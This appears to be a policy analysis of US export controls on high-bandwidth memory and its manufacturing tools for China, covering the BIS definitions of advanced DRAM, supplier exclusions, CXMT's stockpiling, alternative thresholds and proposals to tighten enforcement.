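The first kind of machine etches the holes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered machines that can etch a hole at least ten times as deep as it is wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute, with less than 2 percent variation. At that speed, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. BIS believed the ten-to-one ratio would separate advanced packaging from older processes, and it included speed and uniformity because mass production requires both.

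The second kind is for a later step called the reveal etch. A manufacturer first grinds the wafer thin from the back, then etches away silicon until the ends of the copper connections appear. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven, so the machine has to correct for differences in thickness and stop at the right moment.

These controls cover only part of the work of building a stack. Epoch AI lists the main steps and whether US export controls restrict the tools:

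| Step | Leading suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Accretech | To a limited extent |
| Cutting the wafer into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Hybrid bonding of dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
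| Checking the alignment | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

BIS excluded suppliers in Japan and other partner countries from its equipment rules, so Tokyo Electron can sell Chinese memory makers etching machines that Lam Research cannot. Losing one of two leading suppliers may raise a memory maker's costs or delay its plans, but the company can still etch the holes its memory needs.

Bonding tools will become more important as memory makers adopt hybrid bonding. Besi, the leading maker of hybrid bonding machines, earned 45 percent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. Chinese companies may want some of these machines for processors instead of memory, so the increase doesn't measure HBM production. But a control on bonding tools would now come after Chinese companies have bought many of them.

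CXMT stockpiled tools as well. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis concluding that the company has probably acquired enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, expanding production or moving to newer generations would be harder.

### The definition of advanced DRAM

BIS also restricts supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM, including many items and services that are not on the list of tools above. Whether a factory is covered depends on how BIS defines "advanced", and it changed the definition twice in six weeks.

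| Version | A DRAM chip is advanced if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| December 2024 | a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
| January 2025 | a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a memory density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

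The December figures came from an industry roadmap's description of DRAM with an 18-nanometre half-pitch. A DRAM cell in the usual layout takes up six squares, each with sides equal to the half-pitch, so its area is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the roadmap described a theoretical chip and that real factories at this level made larger cells. The December definition had therefore missed some of the factories BIS meant to cover. Under that definition, a 16-gigabit die counted as advanced by density only if it was smaller than about 56 square millimetres. BIS raised this limit to 80 square millimetres in January.

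The via-count test is the most useful for HBM. A manufacturer could build a stack from DRAM dies with large, old-fashioned cells, and those dies might not count as advanced under the other two tests. But the stack would still need thousands of vias to reach HBM's bandwidth, so the factory would count as advanced.

Memory density depends on capacity, unlike the memory bandwidth density in ECCN 3A090.c. Micron's 8 GB HBM2E stack has a memory density of 0.58 gigabits per square millimetre and the 16 GB version has 1.16, but both have the same bandwidth density. BIS uses memory density to decide which factories to restrict and bandwidth density to decide which stacks need a licence.

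In December, BIS also set the density limit in gigabits but mistakenly added a note telling companies to measure density in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. A company that followed the note would have calculated 0.15 for Micron's 16 GB stack and about 0.2 for the largest HBM3 stack, at 24 GB, both below the limit of 0.288. Every generation up to HBM3 would have fallen below the density limit, although the dies could still have counted as advanced because of their cell size. BIS corrected the note in January.

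The January rule also made it harder for companies to avoid the restrictions by staying off the Entity List. In December, BIS had applied its widest equipment rule only to companies marked with footnote 5 on that list. In January, it extended the rule to any facility making advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, even if the facility's owner was not listed.

### Other ways to write the control

BIS could have limited the total bandwidth of each memory device instead of its bandwidth density. A limit of 400 GB/s would cover HBM2E and everything newer, and a manufacturer could not avoid it by using an oversized package. But that limit alone would leave HBM2 uncontrolled and let designers combine smaller stacks that each fall below it, which is why BIS chose density. BIS could still require a licence for memory that exceeds either limit. This would barely affect ordinary trade, because graphics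 memory chips and server modules are far slower than 400 GB/s.

A capacity limit would work less well. An ordinary 64 GB server module has more capacity than many individual HBM stacks, so BIS would have to combine the limit with a test of speed to avoid controlling common computer parts. Designers could also respond by using shorter stacks. Huawei lists the 950DT with 96 or 144 GB of memory, and both versions have 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version uses stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. A capacity limit would make Huawei spread a large model over more processors, but each processor would still read its memory at full speed.

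A list of generations, such as "HBM2E and later", would be the easiest rule to follow because sellers would not need to measure anything. But a manufacturer could avoid it by giving non-standard memory a new name. Epoch AI thinks CXMT may have designed custom memory for Huawei outside the JEDEC standards, and a foreign supplier could do the same if the rule depended on those standards. BIS would also have to decide how to treat each new generation.

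Such a list could deliberately leave out older memory. Grunewald and Akula argue that BIS should base its controls on the best products China can mass-produce, and should regularly check what those are. Allowing imports of any generation that CXMT already mass-produces would take customers away from CXMT while giving Chinese designers little they couldn't buy at home. Allowing HBM3E imports would be harder to justify while CXMT's yields remain at 20 to 30 percent, because the imports would relieve a shortage.

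Extending the licence requirement to more countries would catch some resales to China that nobody now reviews. The obvious extension would be to groups D:1 and D:4, where advanced processors already need a licence. But the best-known reports of diversion concern companies in Taiwan, which would remain exempt under the partner-country exclusion that BIS uses for processors. A worldwide requirement would cover Taiwan, but BIS would have to either issue a very large number of licences or create an exception so broad that it left most of the trade as it is. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's processors take 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026, and most of it passes through Taiwanese packaging plants.

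BIS could also set a general memory bandwidth limit for finished processors, in place of the company notices and the review policy it has used since 2025. If the control list set that limit at 1,400 GB/s, every seller would know the threshold. The limit would cover the H20 and probably packages with minor logic chips and easily removable memory. It would also cover any network chip with a full-speed HBM4 stack, and American companies would lose sales.

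If the estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is right, they hold about 85 million gigabytes of HBM, nearly four times as much as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support in 2026. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States should keep its controls on AI chips because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Supporters of H200 sales reply that each sale takes a customer away from Huawei. The supporters have a point about BIS's narrow aim of slowing Chinese chip production, since imported processors don't increase Huawei's output. McGuire's position is more consistent with BIS's broader aim of limiting China's access to powerful AI.

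### Harm to allies and help for CXMT

The control cost allied companies some sales, and Samsung had the most to lose. That cost has probably fallen since 2025, because demand from AI companies has created a worldwide memory shortage. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM prices rose 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so Samsung should be able to find other buyers for the stacks it cannot sell to Huawei. The lost sales would matter again if demand fell and Samsung had idle factories.

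Equipment makers are more exposed. Tokyo Electron gets 45 percent of its revenue from China, and Grunewald and Akula report that Japanese lobbying on its behalf helped keep CXMT off the Entity List. This shows why BIS gave partner countries exclusions. A rule that cost Tokyo Electron nearly half its revenue could have ended Japan's cooperation on other tools that the United States wants to keep out of China.

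Critics also argue that the control gave CXMT a protected market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to take about three-quarters of CXMT's HBM in 2026, while Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for the rest. Many of these companies would presumably prefer Korean memory if they could get it. CXMT has customers waiting even though its production line wastes most of its output, so it can sell stacks while it improves the process.

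The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that Chinese leaders had been trying to build an independent chip industry for decades before this control. The control therefore did not create China's ambition, but it could still have made that ambition easier to finance. The DRAM shortage has also helped finance it. Sherri Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, reports that higher profits and greater pricing power have given CXMT more money to expand into HBM. CXMT would have earned much of that money without the HBM control. The control probably sped up CXMT's move into HBM, but it is hard to say by how much because the shortage raised demand for HBM over the same period.

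Companies had little chance to influence the design before it applied to them. In January 2025, BIS extended the deadline for comments on docket BIS-2024-0028 to 14 March, more than two months after companies had to start complying with the HBM control. BIS was still reviewing comments on three earlier chip rules from 2023 and 2024, so anyone objecting to the HBM threshold could expect to wait a long time for an answer.

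### Proposals to tighten the control

Critics who think the control is too weak want BIS to concentrate on tools and enforcement. ChinaTalk and Grunewald and Akula both object that CXMT can still buy advanced chipmaking equipment. Grunewald and Akula propose several changes:

- adding CXMT and companies that package chips for Huawei to the Entity List;
- controlling tools for hybrid bonding, for checking the alignment of dies, and for separating dies with plasma;
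- pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its lithography machines in China;
- announcing future controls with as little warning as possible.

Listing CXMT would apply to all its factories and make it harder for the company to buy American goods unrelated to advanced DRAM. It would change less for the factories that make HBM, because the January 2025 rule already covers advanced DRAM production by unlisted companies. The exclusion for partner countries is a larger gap, because it would continue to exempt most sales by Tokyo Electron. Grunewald and Akula recognise this and suggest that BIS revoke Japan's exclusion as a last resort. They also report that BIS considered listing CXMT in 2025 but seems to have dropped the idea for diplomatic reasons.

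New controls on bonding tools would depend on allies even more. Besi is Dutch, DISCO is Japanese, and EV Group, which makes machines for bonding whole wafers, is Austrian. The United States could claim jurisdiction over their machines because they contain chips made with American tools, but these governments would object if it did so without their agreement. Grunewald and Akula would put speed ahead of allied approval. The purchase of 7 million stacks in one month supports their case for announcing controls quickly, but it is a weaker argument for acting alone on tools, because a Chinese buyer could still get them if even one government refused to cooperate.

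On enforcement, Grunewald and Akula support the President's request for a BIS budget of $303 million, an increase of 60 percent. They also support the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. The bill would use fines for export violations to pay the people who reported them. Grunewald and Akula want these rewards to cover HBM smuggling. Informants could be particularly useful because outsiders now estimate the size of that trade mainly from distributors' revenue.

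How much smuggling matters also depends on whether Huawei's output is compared with Nvidia's or with what Huawei could make without smuggled memory. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers. This would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls it implausible. Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, but it would be about eleven times what Huawei could make with Chinese memory alone. Even a small fraction of that smuggling would therefore undo much of the delay that BIS wanted to cause.
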